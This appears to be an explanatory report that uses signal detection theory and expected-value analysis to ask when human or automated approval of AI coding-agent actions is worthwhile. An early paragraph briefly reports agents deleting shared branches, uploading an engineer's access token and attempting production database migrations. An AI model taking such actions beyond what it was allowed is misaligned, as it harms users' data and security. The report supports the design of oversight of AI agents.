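# Signal detection models of the expected value of a human approval step

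## An approval step as a detection task

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a computer, such as editing files, running commands and sending data over networks. Many agents wait for a person's permission before taking some of these actions. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project. The agent writes a command that deletes a list of branches, and a prompt shows the developer the command with the choice to approve or reject it. The command would delete the copies that the whole team shares, but the developer may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

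Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, has logged a similar case. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes remote branches lost to a misread instruction, an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another that attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production system. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an approval policy that sets when it must ask. An automated check now handles many of these approvals for Claude Code users. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that the check would become the default on several subscription plans from August 14, but still recommended that people review high-stakes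 changes to production infrastructure themselves.

The developer at the prompt has the same kind of problem as a radiologist with an X-ray or an inspector on a production line. Each must choose between two answers using imperfect evidence, and either answer can be wrong. Signal detection theory is the standard mathematical treatment of such problems. It describes the decision-maker with two numbers, one for how well they tell the two kinds of case apart and one for how much suspicion they need before they act. We can work out whether an approval step is worth having from those two numbers, how often the agent proposes something bad, and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

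### The four outcomes

A proposed action is bad if it should not run, and good otherwise. The reviewer either rejects it or approves it, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| **Action is bad** | Hit (share H of bad actions) | Miss (share 1 − H) |
| **Action is good** | False rejection (share F of good actions) | Correct approval (share 1 − F) |

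The bad action is the "signal", so a hit means rejecting a bad action. H is the hit rate, and F is the false rejection rate, called the "false alarm rate" in older literature. Engineers who build automated checks usually report the same quantities as a false-negative rate (1 − H) and a false-positive rate (F). The base rate p is the share of proposed actions reaching the reviewer that are bad.

H and F each describe one row of the table, and p determines how many actions fall in each row. If p = 0.001, then 10 of 10,000 commands are bad and 9,990 are good. A reviewer with H = 93% and F = 31% lets through, on average, fewer than one of the 10 bad commands and turns down about 3,100 of the good ones.

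### The Gaussian model

Signal detection theory applies to approving a command even though the developer can read every character of it, because the text may not show whether the command is harmful. O'Brien and Feldman explain this kind of uncertainty in *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks* with the example of height. Someone who learns that a person is 5 feet 6 inches tall still cannot be sure whether the person is a man or a woman, because the two distributions of height overlap there. They cite a 1971 experiment by Kubovy, Rapoport and Tversky in which people classified heights as male or female, and the participants' measured sensitivity agreed with what the overlap implied. Similarly, a recursive delete may clear a scratch folder or destroy somebody's only copy of a file, and the text on the screen can be identical in both cases.

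The simplest version of the theory assumes that each action gives the reviewer an impression of how bad it is, represented by a single number x. For example, a path containing the word "production" raises x, and a familiar test command lowers it. Because x varies among good actions and among bad ones, the model gives each group a normal distribution. Both distributions have the same standard deviation, which is used as the unit of measurement. The distance between their means is the sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). Zero is set midway between the means, so the good actions have a mean of −d′/2 and the bad ones a mean of +d′/2.

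The reviewer rejects whenever x exceeds a fixed level c, the criterion. A negative c means that the reviewer rejects readily, a positive c that they need a good deal of suspicion first. The hit rate is then the part of the bad distribution that lies above c, and the false rejection rate is the part of the good distribution that lies above the same point:

H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Φ is the function that turns a number of standard deviations into the share of a normal distribution lying below it. Its inverse, z, turns a share back into standard deviations, so anyone who knows H and F can recover the reviewer's two parameters:

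d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) give the standard worked example in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. If d′ = 2 and c = −0.5, then H = Φ(1.5) = 0.933 and F = Φ(−0.5) = 0.309, the rates of the reviewer above. Conversely, z(0.933) = 1.5 and z(0.309) = −0.5, so d′ is their difference, 2, and c is minus half their sum, −0.5.

A likelihood ratio can also describe the reviewer's cut-off. At any x, this ratio is the height of the bad distribution divided by the height of the good one, so it measures how many times more probable that impression is if the action is bad than if it is good. For two normal curves with equal spread, the ratio is e raised to the power d′x. It always grows with x, so a cut-off on x is also a cut-off on the likelihood ratio. Its value at the criterion is β, and ln β = d′ × c. In the worked example, ln β = −1 and β =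 0.37, so this reviewer rejects some commands whose appearance is up to 2.7 times more probable for a good action than for a bad one. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much harm a miss does.

Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal-spread assumption "particularly suspect", and approve/reject data cannot test it, because a single pair of H and F fits the model perfectly whether or not the assumption is true. Testing it requires graded ratings of suspicion. Small samples are also a problem. A reviewer who rejects all 10 of 10 planted bad commands has H = 1, and z(1) is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false rejections and 1 to the number of trials of each kind, which turns 10 out of 10 into 95.5%. If one command in 1,000 is bad, a team could collect logs for a long time before it had even 10 bad commands to count.

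### Strictness and the ROC curve

A reviewer with fixed sensitivity can choose any criterion. The table shows how a reviewer with d′ = 2 would handle the same 10,000 commands under different criteria, ordered from strict to lenient.

| Criterion c | H | F | Bad commands run (of 10) | Good commands rejected (of 9,990) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 0.2 | 4,995 | 50.0% |
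| −0.5 | 93.3% | 30.9% | 0.7 | 3,082 | 69.2% |
| 0 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 1.6 | 1,585 | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 6.7% | 3.1 | 667 | 93.3% |
| 1.0 | 50.0% | 2.3% | 5.0 | 227 | 97.7% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, whose name comes from radar, plots H against F for every possible c. It runs from H = F = 0, where the reviewer approves everything, to H = F = 1, where they reject everything, and neither policy requires a reviewer. When d′ = 0, the curve is the straight diagonal between these two points, where H equals F. Greater sensitivity bows the curve up towards the ideal of H = 1 and F = 0.

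A reviewer who becomes stricter moves along the same curve, while one who becomes more sensitive moves to a higher curve. Compare the reviewer in the second row with a colleague whose d′ is only 1 and who wants to catch the same 93.3% of bad commands. The colleague can do this by lowering c to −1, but will then reject 69% of good commands instead of 31%. Their catch rates are equal, so only the rejections of good commands show the difference between them. The area under the curve also reflects this difference and doesn't depend on the criterion. It is 0.92 for d′ = 2 and 0.76 for d′ = 1, which means that the more sensitive reviewer, shown one bad and one good command side by side, would pick out the bad one 92% of the time.

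An experiment with language models shows that a reviewer can become far more suspicious while catching almost no additional errors. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models accept or reject restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. The models could always see reviews that exposed the fault, but they received different accounts of how carefully the recommending assistant had checked its work. Across the five models, the hit rate rose from 99.3% with no account to 100% with the most detailed one. In the most susceptible model, false rejections rose from 58% to 96%. The effect was concentrated in three of the five models, and hit rates were inflated because the errors could always be found, so these results don't predict how a developer would behave.

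The distinction between sensitivity and criterion also affects which remedies work. Quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items later in a shift. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in criterion, and that this finding has led to remedies that would fail if the problem were sensitivity. Telling a developer to be more careful may well lower the criterion c, but it will not help them see that a branch name refers to the shared copy, whereas a better prompt might.

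### Accuracy, approval rate and trust

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor guide to sensitivity when bad actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 is bad, a reviewer who approves everything is 99.9% accurate but catches none of the bad actions. In the table above, accuracy rises from 50.0% to 97.7% as the hit rate falls by half, even though d′ stays at 2. Accuracy also changes with the threshold on a test set with equal numbers of good and bad commands, where the same reviewer scores 84% at c = 0 and 74% at c = −1. Equal accuracy can also hide a difference. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared two styles of AI decision aid and found that they differed in the threshold people applied to the evidence, and therefore in the pattern of people's errors.

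The approval rate is even less informative. It equals 1 − pH − (1 − p)F, so at p = 0.001 the hit rate barely affects it. If two reviewers have the same false rejection rate, but one catches every bad command and the other catches none, their approval rates differ by only a tenth of a percentage point. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts and suggests that many of them click through by reflex. The approval rate alone cannot establish this, though it may be true. If one command in 1,000 is bad, a reviewer with d′ = 2 who approves 97% of commands catches about 54% of the bad ones, while a reviewer who rejects 3% at random catches 3%. A flawless reviewer would approve 99.9%. Better evidence for Anthropic's interpretation comes from a separate test in which paid testers caught fewer than one in seven planted dangerous commands.

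Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic attributes this to closer scrutiny. It could equally reflect a lower criterion for rejecting plans, or plans that more often miss what the user wanted. Distinguishing these explanations requires an independent judgement of which plans were bad.

Trust is different again, because it is an attitude towards the agent. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people who take advice from an AI system, with separate parameters for their ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and their general tendency to accept advice whatever its quality. (Its sign convention is the reverse of ours, so a negative c there means accepting.) Trust in the everyday sense corresponds mostly to the tendency to accept. A developer who has watched an agent work for a month without mishap might drift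 from c = 0 to c = 1, which lowers their hit rate from 84% to 50% but doesn't change how well they can tell good commands from bad. A colleague who distrusts all agents and rejects every second command without reading it has very little trust and no sensitivity. In the advice model, a greater readiness to accept improves the result when the AI is more accurate than the person, so more trust is sometimes the right response.

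### From radar to AI oversight

Signal detection theory came out of military electronics. According to Acoustics Today (2021), Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall of the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan wrote mathematical papers on ideal signal detectors in the 1950s, and Spike Tanner applied the ideas to human perception. David Green, then a graduate student, and John Swets developed them into a general account of how people detect and discriminate sensory stimuli. Their 1966 book, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, became the standard reference. Other researchers applied the method to medical diagnosis, jury decisions and industrial inspection.

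Sorkin and Woods (1985) came closest to describing an approval prompt in *Systems with Human Monitors*. On flight decks and in automated factories and power-plant control rooms, an automated subsystem raises an alert and a human operator confirms or dismisses it. They modelled the pair as a single detection system, in which person and machine watch partly correlated noisy channels, and found that the best alarm setting for the machine alone is not the best for the pair. This analysis is possible because, as Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) point out in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, signal detection theory provides a common metric for human, machine and joint performance. A developer's d′ can be compared directly with a classifier's, provided they judge the same commands.

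In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2025) apply signal detection theory to the human oversight that laws and ethical guidelines now demand for high-risk AI. They argue that oversight reduces risk only if people reliably detect the system's errors, which they define as both inaccurate and unfair outputs. They propose analysing that detection through sensitivity and response bias, and give examples of features of the task, the system and the person that may affect each. They call this framework "promising" but do not measure how well people detect errors. Their paper supports describing a reviewer by d′ and c but gives no reason to expect particular values of either.

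Related empirical work has begun to appear. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI system had extracted, and how the information was presented affected how well they caught errors. *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (2026), which studies unfairness but does not involve an AI system, describes itself as a first step from conceptual to empirical use of signal detection theory. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a later framework from an overlapping group, counts error detection as one of three ways in which oversight can be effective, alongside taking over when the system fails and achieving more jointly than either the person or the system could alone. Approving or rejecting a single command is error detection in this sense.

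Langer and colleagues point out that nobody can count hits and misses on unfair outputs without first choosing a standard of fairness, since the same output can be a hit under one standard and a false alarm under another. The same problem arises with commands. Whether the branch deletion was bad depends on what the developer meant by "clean up", so two people labelling the log afterwards could label it differently, and they would then also disagree about p, H and F.

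## When a fallible check is worth having

A team that removes an approval prompt has to either allow or block every command the prompt covered. Neither rule needs a reviewer, so a review is worth having only if its expected value is higher than that of both rules. Whether it is depends on H and F, how often the agent proposes something bad, and the value of each outcome.

L is the loss avoided by rejecting a bad action, net of any cost of repair. B is the cost of a false rejection, which may be a delay, rework or a lost benefit. k is the cost of one review in time and interruption, which the team incurs whatever the verdict. The example from here on is a coding agent whose commands have illustrative values of L = $10,000, B = $5 and k = $0.10. That value of k equals six seconds of work by a developer who costs $60 an hour.

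### Review against running everything

If every command runs, the good ones cost nothing and the bad ones cost L each, so the expected loss per command is pL. A review changes this in three places. The reviewer still misses a share 1 − H of the bad commands, which costs p(1 − H)L. False rejections cost (1 − p)FB, and the review itself costs k. The value of review is the first loss minus the second:

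V = pL − [p(1 − H)L + (1 − p)FB + k]

V = pHL − (1 − p)FB − k

Suppose a weak reviewer catches 13.6% of bad commands and rejects 3% of good ones. The catch rate comes from the paid testers mentioned earlier and the 3% from Anthropic's users, so nobody has observed both rates in a single group. If 1 command in 1,000 is bad, then among 10,000 commands the reviewer catches an average of 1.36 of the 10 bad ones, which saves $13,600. They also reject about 300 good commands, at a cost of $1,500, and the 10,000 reviews cost $1,000. Compared with running every command without review, the net saving is about $11,100, or $1.11 per command, even though the reviewer misses about six of every seven bad commands.

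At 1 bad command in 10,000 the result is different. The expected saving falls to $1,360, while the false rejections and the reviews still cost $2,500 between them, so the review loses about $1,140. Setting V to zero and solving for p gives the base rate at which review begins to pay:

lower end = (FB + k) / (HL + FB)

The numerator is the cost of a review when the command is good. For the weak reviewer, that is 15 cents of expected false rejections plus 10 cents for looking, so the lower end is $0.25 / $1,360.15, or about 1 bad command in 5,400. Below its lower end, a check isn't worth having even if it is sensitive to errors, because there are too few errors to find. *HALLMARK* (2026), an evaluation of tools that check citations, found this limit for language models, which cost about a hundred times as much per citation as rule-based tools. They are worth using only where faulty citations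 are common or where people later in the process filter out the false alarms.

### Review against blocking everything

Blocking everything would be absurd for an agent as a whole, which could then do nothing. For one kind of command it is an ordinary policy. A team can forbid its agent to delete shared branches, for instance, and have developers do that by hand. Such a ban stops every bad command, and its only cost is the good commands it stops too, so the expected loss is (1 − p)B. Review saves the following amount compared with the ban:

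(1 − p)(1 − F)B − p(1 − H)L − k

Good commands that the reviewer lets through are now the benefit, and missed bad commands are the main cost. Setting this expression to zero gives the base rate at which a ban becomes the better choice:

upper end = [(1 − F)B − k] / [(1 − H)L + (1 − F)B]

For the weak reviewer the upper end is $4.75 / $8,644.85, or about 1 in 1,800. The review that looked profitable above is therefore worse than a ban. At 1 bad command in 1,000, running everything loses $10.00 per command, the weak review loses $8.89, and a ban loses $5.00. A team that compared the review only with running everything would see that it saves $1.11 per command, but would miss that a ban saves another $3.89.

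The comparison assumes that B stays at $5 when the ban stops all the good commands rather than a few. That is reasonable if developers can easily do the banned step themselves. If the ban makes whole tasks impossible, the true cost of blocking is higher, and the upper end rises too.

### What a verdict has to change

The span between the two ends is the review range. To see when it exists at all, suppose that review is free, so k = 0, and write the base rate as odds, p/(1 − p). Review then beats both running and blocking when

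(F/H) × (B/L) < p/(1 − p) < [(1 − F)/(1 − H)] × (B/L)

B/L appears on both sides, so it cancels, and there are odds between the two ends exactly when F/H < (1 − F)/(1 − H). Multiplying out gives F − FH < H − FH, which simplifies to F < H. A free review is therefore worth having over some range of odds whenever the reviewer rejects bad commands even slightly more often than good ones. If H equals F, as it does for someone who rejects 3% of commands at random, the two ends meet at a single point.

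Two likelihood ratios, one for each verdict the reviewer can give, determine how wide the range is. A rejection is H/F times as probable for a bad command as for a good one, and an approval is (1 − H)/(1 − F) times as probable. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a command is bad after a verdict are the odds before it multiplied by that verdict's ratio. Running and blocking have the same expected loss when the odds are B/L, or 1 to 2,000 in the standing example. At the lower end of the range, a rejection raises the odds exactly to B/L, and at the upper end, an approval lowers them exactly to B/L. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, derive the two ends of the range for a diagnostic test in this way.

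Outside the range, the verdict shouldn't change what a team trying to minimize expected losses does. The weak reviewer's rejection multiplies the odds that a command is bad by 4.5, and their approval multiplies them by 0.89. If 1 command in 10,000 is bad, a rejection raises the chance to about 1 in 2,200, which is still low enough to run the command. If 1 in 1,000 is bad, an approval lowers the chance only to about 1 in 1,120, which is still high enough to block it. A medical chapter from the National Academies Press makes the same point with an exercise test. The probability of disease is 0.98 after an abnormal result and 0.76 after a normal one, so the test doesn't change the decision of a doctor who would treat at either probability.

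Once review costs something, H has to exceed F by a margin. The condition becomes

(H − F) × LB/(L + B) > k

In the running example, LB/(L + B) is just under $5, so a ten-cent review can be worth its cost at some base rate only if H exceeds F by more than about two percentage points. The weak reviewer meets this condition, with a difference of 10.6 points.

### A weak and a strong reviewer

Compared with the weak reviewer, a strong one might catch 89% of bad commands and reject 0.4% of good ones, which are the rates for Anthropic's automated check. The 0.4% comes from 10,000 real tool calls, according to the blog gu-log (2026), and the 89% from a different set of commands. A machine's verdict may cost much less than ten cents, but keeping k the same isolates the effect of H and F.

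| | Weak reviewer | Strong reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H | 13.6% | 89% |
| False rejection rate F | 3% | 0.4% |
| Lower end of the range | $0.25 / $1,360.15 = 1 in 5,400 | $0.12 / $8,900.02 = 1 in 74,000 |
| Upper end of the range | $4.75 / $8,644.85 = 1 in 1,800 | $4.88 / $1,104.98 = 1 in 230 |
| Greatest saving per command over the better fixed rule | $0.43 | $4.33 |

The expected losses per command at several base rates are as follows.

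| Base rate | Run everything | Block everything | Weak review | Strong review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $0.10 | $5.00 | $0.34 | $0.13 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1.00 | $5.00 | $1.11 | $0.23 |
| 1 in 2,001 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $4.57 | $0.67 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10.00 | $5.00 | $8.89 | $1.22 |
| 1 in 100 | $100.00 | $4.95 | $86.65 | $11.12 |

Both ranges include 1 in 2,001, as would the range for any other reviewer with the same values of L and B. At that base rate pL equals (1 − p)B, so running everything and blocking everything have the same expected loss. As p rises, review's advantage over running everything grows because there are more bad commands to catch, while its advantage over blocking everything shrinks because there are more bad commands to miss. The saving over the better fixed rule is therefore greatest where the two rules tie, and if a review is worth anything at any base rate,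 it is worth something there. A team at 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 100 hardly needs a reviewer's advice because one fixed rule is plainly better, but at 1 in 2,001 it has no reason to prefer either rule, so any information helps.

The weak reviewer's range is narrow enough to be a practical problem. Its upper end is only three times its lower end, so a team has to know its base rate to within a factor of three before it can say that the review is worthwhile. If the true rate is 1 in 3,000, a log of 10,000 commands would contain about three bad ones on average and could easily contain one or six. The team would struggle to tell whether its rate was inside the range, even if it could label every command correctly. The strong reviewer's range spans a factor of more than 300, so a rough estimate of the base rate is usually enough.

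The ten-cent cost of a review limits the strong reviewer's useful range at the lower end. If review were free, it would be useful down to 1 bad command in 445,000 instead of 1 in 74,000. The 11% of bad commands that the reviewer misses limit the upper end, which free review would move only from 1 in 226 to 1 in 222. Cheaper review therefore helps with routine commands that are almost always safe, but barely helps with dangerous ones.

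### The same calculation in medicine

Doctors face this choice whenever they can treat a patient, leave the patient alone or order a test first. Disease corresponds to the bad action, and treatment corresponds to rejection. Treatment benefits the ill by L and harms the healthy by B, and the test costs k.

Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, trace the formula back to 1884, when Charles Peirce calculated the average profit from predicting tornadoes. In this report's symbols, it was pHL − (1 − p)FB. Peirce did not consider places where tornadoes are so likely that people would take precautions without a forecast, so he set no upper limit on the probabilities at which a forecast is worth having. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, gave both limits. They advised doctors to withhold treatment when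 the probability of disease is below a "testing" threshold, to treat without further tests when it is above a "test-treatment" threshold, and to test only between the two. Böttcher and Felder include the cost of the test, and their two thresholds match the ends of the review range term for term. They also show that a test is most valuable when treating and not treating are equally good, and that its value there, before subtracting the cost of the test, is proportional to H − F, known as the Youden index.

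A team that can't put a dollar figure on a bad command may prefer the version in *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006). It starts from the probability of disease at which a patient would just accept treatment, because that probability shows how the patient weighs the two mistakes. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more. The odds at 20% are 1 to 4, so he regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Likewise, someone who would block a command only if its chance of being bad exceeded 1 in 2,001 regards a miss as 2,000 times as bad as a false rejection.

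Dividing V by L turns it into their measure, net benefit:

V/L = pH − (1 − p)F × (B/L) − k/L

The check's value is now measured in bad commands caught instead of dollars, and B/L converts false rejections into an equivalent number of catches. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, call the last term "test harm" and find it by asking how many patients a doctor would put through a perfect test to find one case. In the standing example, the corresponding number is 100,000 commands checked to catch one bad one.

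A team can also use Vickers and Elkin's approach to find which losses would justify review at a fixed base rate. In the 2019 guide's hypothetical study, 10% of the men have high-grade cancer, and a test finds 40% of those cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the other men. By the formulas above, the test, if free, is worth using for men whose biopsy threshold is between about 7% and 31%. Men with a lower threshold should have the biopsy without the test, and those with a higher one should have neither. For commands with a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a free review by the weak reviewer is worthwhile only if the loss from a bad command is between 220 and 1,120 times the loss from a false rejection. For the strong reviewer, the range is 4.5 to about 9,000 times. Most teams know L only very roughly, so this wider range is another advantage of a good reviewer that comparing hit rates would not reveal.

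In tuberculosis, the range of probabilities that justifies testing shifts widely with the stakes. De Rooij and colleagues report estimates for patients who also have HIV, based on clinicians' responses to hypothetical cases and on a single genetic test. For a stable inpatient with possible tuberculosis of the lungs or elsewhere outside the brain, clinicians wanted the probability of tuberculosis to be about 80% before treating, and the test was worth ordering when that probability was between 8.2% and 97%. For an unstable patient, the treatment threshold fell to 3.4% and the testing range to between 0.08% and 23%. The test was equally accurate in both cases, and the ranges differed only because delaying treatment would do more harm to the unstable patient.

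The same review gives a reason to be careful when estimating L and B. When researchers calculated the treatment threshold for lung tuberculosis from the harms of the disease and the drugs, they got 2% to 3%. When they asked clinicians directly, the answers ranged from 20% to 50%. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that clinicians give extra weight to harm they cause themselves, and that the formula omits pressures such as scarce resources. A developer asked to block a command because it has a 1 in 1,500 chance of being bad would probably be reluctant too. The developer may be underrating a rare disaster, or the $5 figure may leave out part of the cost of being stopped. The formula can't determine which explanation is right, but it does make the disagreement visible.

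Like the medical thresholds, this calculation treats H and F as fixed. But a doctor reading a continuous test result can choose a different cut-off for patients at different risk, and Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that fixing the cut-off makes the testing range too narrow. A reviewer who adjusts their criterion to the base rate would likewise be useful over a wider range than the table gives.

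### Models with a perfect reviewer

Much of the writing on AI agents leaves out the reviewer's mistakes. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) criticizes approval gates in agent frameworks for assuming "a perfect human" who is always available and always reliable. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) make a similar assumption in their textbook, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, where they model an agent that sends some actions to a person for review and runs the rest unreviewed. A reviewed action incurs only the cost of the review. An unreviewed action carries an expected harm, which can grow as more actions run unreviewed, because one error may lead to another. If errors don't spread this way, the best policy in their model is to review everything when the expected harm exceeds the review cost, and nothing otherwise.

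In the standing example, the paper's rule is to review once pL exceeds ten cents, which happens at 1 bad command in 100,000. The weak reviewer isn't worth using until the rate reaches 1 in 5,400, where the expected harm is $1.84 per command. Between those two rates, a team following the rule would review every command at a loss. The model has no option to block, but if we add one, a perfect reviewer is worth having until 98% of commands are bad, and the weak reviewer only until 1 in 1,800 are. Darapaneni and colleagues call their model conceptual and say that nobody has estimated its parameters, so they don't offer it as a guide to any particular deployment. But its main lesson, that the right place for approval follows from the ratio of harm to review cost, holds only if the reviewer is nearly perfect.

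*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) gets closer. Its checks catch only some of the errors that one stage of an AI pipeline passes to the next, and a better check is worth buying if its extra price is less than the extra loss it prevents. The paper's model still assigns no loss to false rejections. For the weak reviewer, this puts the lower end at 1 in 13,600, so including misses makes a large part of the correction. Including false rejections as well raises it to 1 in 5,400. For the strong reviewer, the lower end is 1 in 100,000 if we assume perfection, 1 in 89,000 with misses, and 1 in 74,000 with both misses and false rejections. Assuming a perfect reviewer therefore causes little error when the reviewer is very good, but a large error when the reviewer clicks through prompts.

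Small changes in the assumed quality of human review matter even when it stays fairly high. *READY or Not* (2026), which examines how to decide when a business can rely on an agent, varies the assumed success rate of human review. Lowering it from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases that had to go to a person by 23 percentage points. At 80%, 311 of the 496 policies met their reliability target only by sending every case to a person, which left the agent with nothing to decide.

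A poor check that does harm when applied to every case can still help when applied selectively. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models several AI workers who vote on an answer and a verifier who can overrule them. In one setting, the workers fall into a shared failure 10% of the time. The verifier is always wrong during those failures and right 98% of the time otherwise. Checking every case gave an error rate of 11.80%, slightly worse than the 11.57% with no checks. Checking only the closest votes, about 8% of cases, lowered it to 10.39%. Close votes give a fixed rule the least information, much like commands near the 1 in 2,001 point.

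### An experiment with AI reviewers

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, measured what happens when reviewers differ in both H and F. The language model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems with numerical answers and got 52 right. Other models reviewed its solutions without seeing the correct answers. When a reviewer rejected a solution, it wrote a critique, and the original model had one chance to revise. Every reviewer judged the same 100 solutions, so differences in the results come from the reviews and the revisions that followed.

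| Reviewer | H (of 48 wrong answers) | F (of 52 right answers) | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52% |
| The same model | 85% | 35% | 9 | 3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56% | 2% | 12 | 0 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 52% |

The model reviewing its own work caught the most errors, but it also rejected 18 of its 52 correct answers, and its 6-point gain in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.146). The reviewer from another model family, gpt-oss-20b, caught fewer errors but rejected only one correct answer, and its 12-point gain was significant (p = 0.0005). The two final accuracies did not differ significantly (p = 0.238), so the experiment doesn't establish that gpt-oss-20b was the better reviewer overall. Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems itself, accepted nearly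 everything. Its review changed no answers and doubled token use, so it incurred k without improving accuracy.

Self-review could have done much worse. In 15 of the 18 false rejections, the original model kept its correct answer despite the critique. In the other three, it followed the critique and its new answer was wrong. Tanveer calculates that if the model had followed the critique every time, accuracy would have fallen below the 52% it achieved with no review. The harm from a false rejection therefore depends heavily on what the agent does next, so a low count of damaged answers does not show that the reviewer is rarely mistaken.

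This was a small study with one solver and one narrow type of problem. The reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution. A rate limit also cut off 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, and Tanveer counted these as approvals, so the model's true hit rate may be higher. The two main reviewers differed in sensitivity as well as strictness. With the usual correction for small counts, d′ was about 2.1 for gpt-oss-20b and 1.4 for self-review.

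Tanveer concludes that precision, meaning how often a rejection is justified, should matter more than the detection rate when choosing a reviewer. That fits the experiment, where a caught error still had to be repaired. Self-review's 41 correct rejections led to 9 repairs, while gpt-oss-20b's 27 led to 12. At an approval prompt, though, rejecting a bad command stops it at once and saves all of L, so the detection rate matters more there.

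With these two pairs of rates in the standing example, gpt-oss-20b, which rejects fewer commands, would be worth having as a reviewer when between about 1 in 29,000 and 1 in 910 commands are bad. Self-review, which rejects more, would be worth having between about 1 in 4,700 and 1 in 460. The two would be equally valuable at about 1 in 1,800. If bad commands are rarer than that, the team should prefer the reviewer that seldom rejects good ones, as Tanveer advises. If they are more common, the reviewer that wrongly rejects a third of the good commands is the better choice, because each additional catch saves $10,000 and each additional false rejection costs $5.

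## The best criterion for rejecting an action

When 1 command in 1,000 is bad, the weak reviewer in the running example does worse than a ban. That reviewer's hit rate of 13.6% and false rejection rate of 3% are one point on an ROC curve. If both rates belonged to one person, that person would have a d′ of about 0.8 and a criterion (c) of about 1.5. If they became much readier to reject and moved to c = −0.89, they would catch 90% of the bad commands and reject 69% of the good ones. The expected loss would fall from $8.89 per command to $4.55, slightly below the $5.00 of a ban, although the reviewer would be no better at telling bad commands from good.

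### Where another catch stops paying

Suppose 10 of 10,000 commands are bad. Each percentage point added to the hit rate (H) stops 0.1 more bad commands on average, which saves $1,000. Each point added to the false rejection rate (F) rejects about 100 more good commands, which costs $500. Lowering the criterion raises both rates, so it is worthwhile as long as each additional point of F adds more than half a point of H. The reviewer rejects the most suspicious commands first, so H rises much faster than F at the start. As the criterion falls, each additional point of F adds steadily less H, and the reviewer should stop lowering the criterion when that gain reaches half a point.

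The general rule comes from the value formula, V = pHL − (1 − p)FB − k. If a slightly lower criterion raises the hit rate by dH and the false rejection rate by dF, V changes by pL × dH − (1 − p)B × dF. At the best criterion this change is zero, which gives

dH/dF = ((1 − p)/p) × (B/L) = β*

The left-hand side is the slope of the ROC curve. It equals the likelihood ratio at the criterion, because moving c down by a sliver adds the height of the bad distribution to H and the height of the good distribution to F, each multiplied by the width of the sliver. In the equal-spread normal model, the slope falls all the way along the curve, so exactly one point has the slope β*, and V is greatest there. Since ln β = d′ × c, the best criterion is

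c* = ln β* / d′

The review cost k has dropped out. It affects whether a team should review at all, but not how suspicious the reviewer should be.

Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived this result for signal detectors in 1954. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) recommends it for any repeated yes-or-no diagnosis, from tumours to cracked aircraft wings. Their version gives each of the four outcomes its own value, but these values affect the criterion only through the ratio of two sums. L corresponds to the benefit of a hit plus the harm of a miss, and B to the benefit of a correct approval plus the harm of a false rejection.

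For a single command, the same rule is to reject it if the probability that it is bad exceeds B/(L + B), which is 1 in 2,001 here. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of how to allocate donated kidneys, uses a threshold of the same form, 1/(1 + cost ratio). The threshold doesn't depend on the base rate, but β*, the factor by which the evidence must raise the odds to reach it, does.

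### Base rates and stakes

The first factor in β*, (1 − p)/p, is the odds that a command is good before anyone looks at it. When bad commands are rare, most suspicious-looking commands are good, so the reviewer should require stronger evidence before rejecting one. The second factor, B/L, reduces the evidence required when a miss does much more harm than a false rejection.

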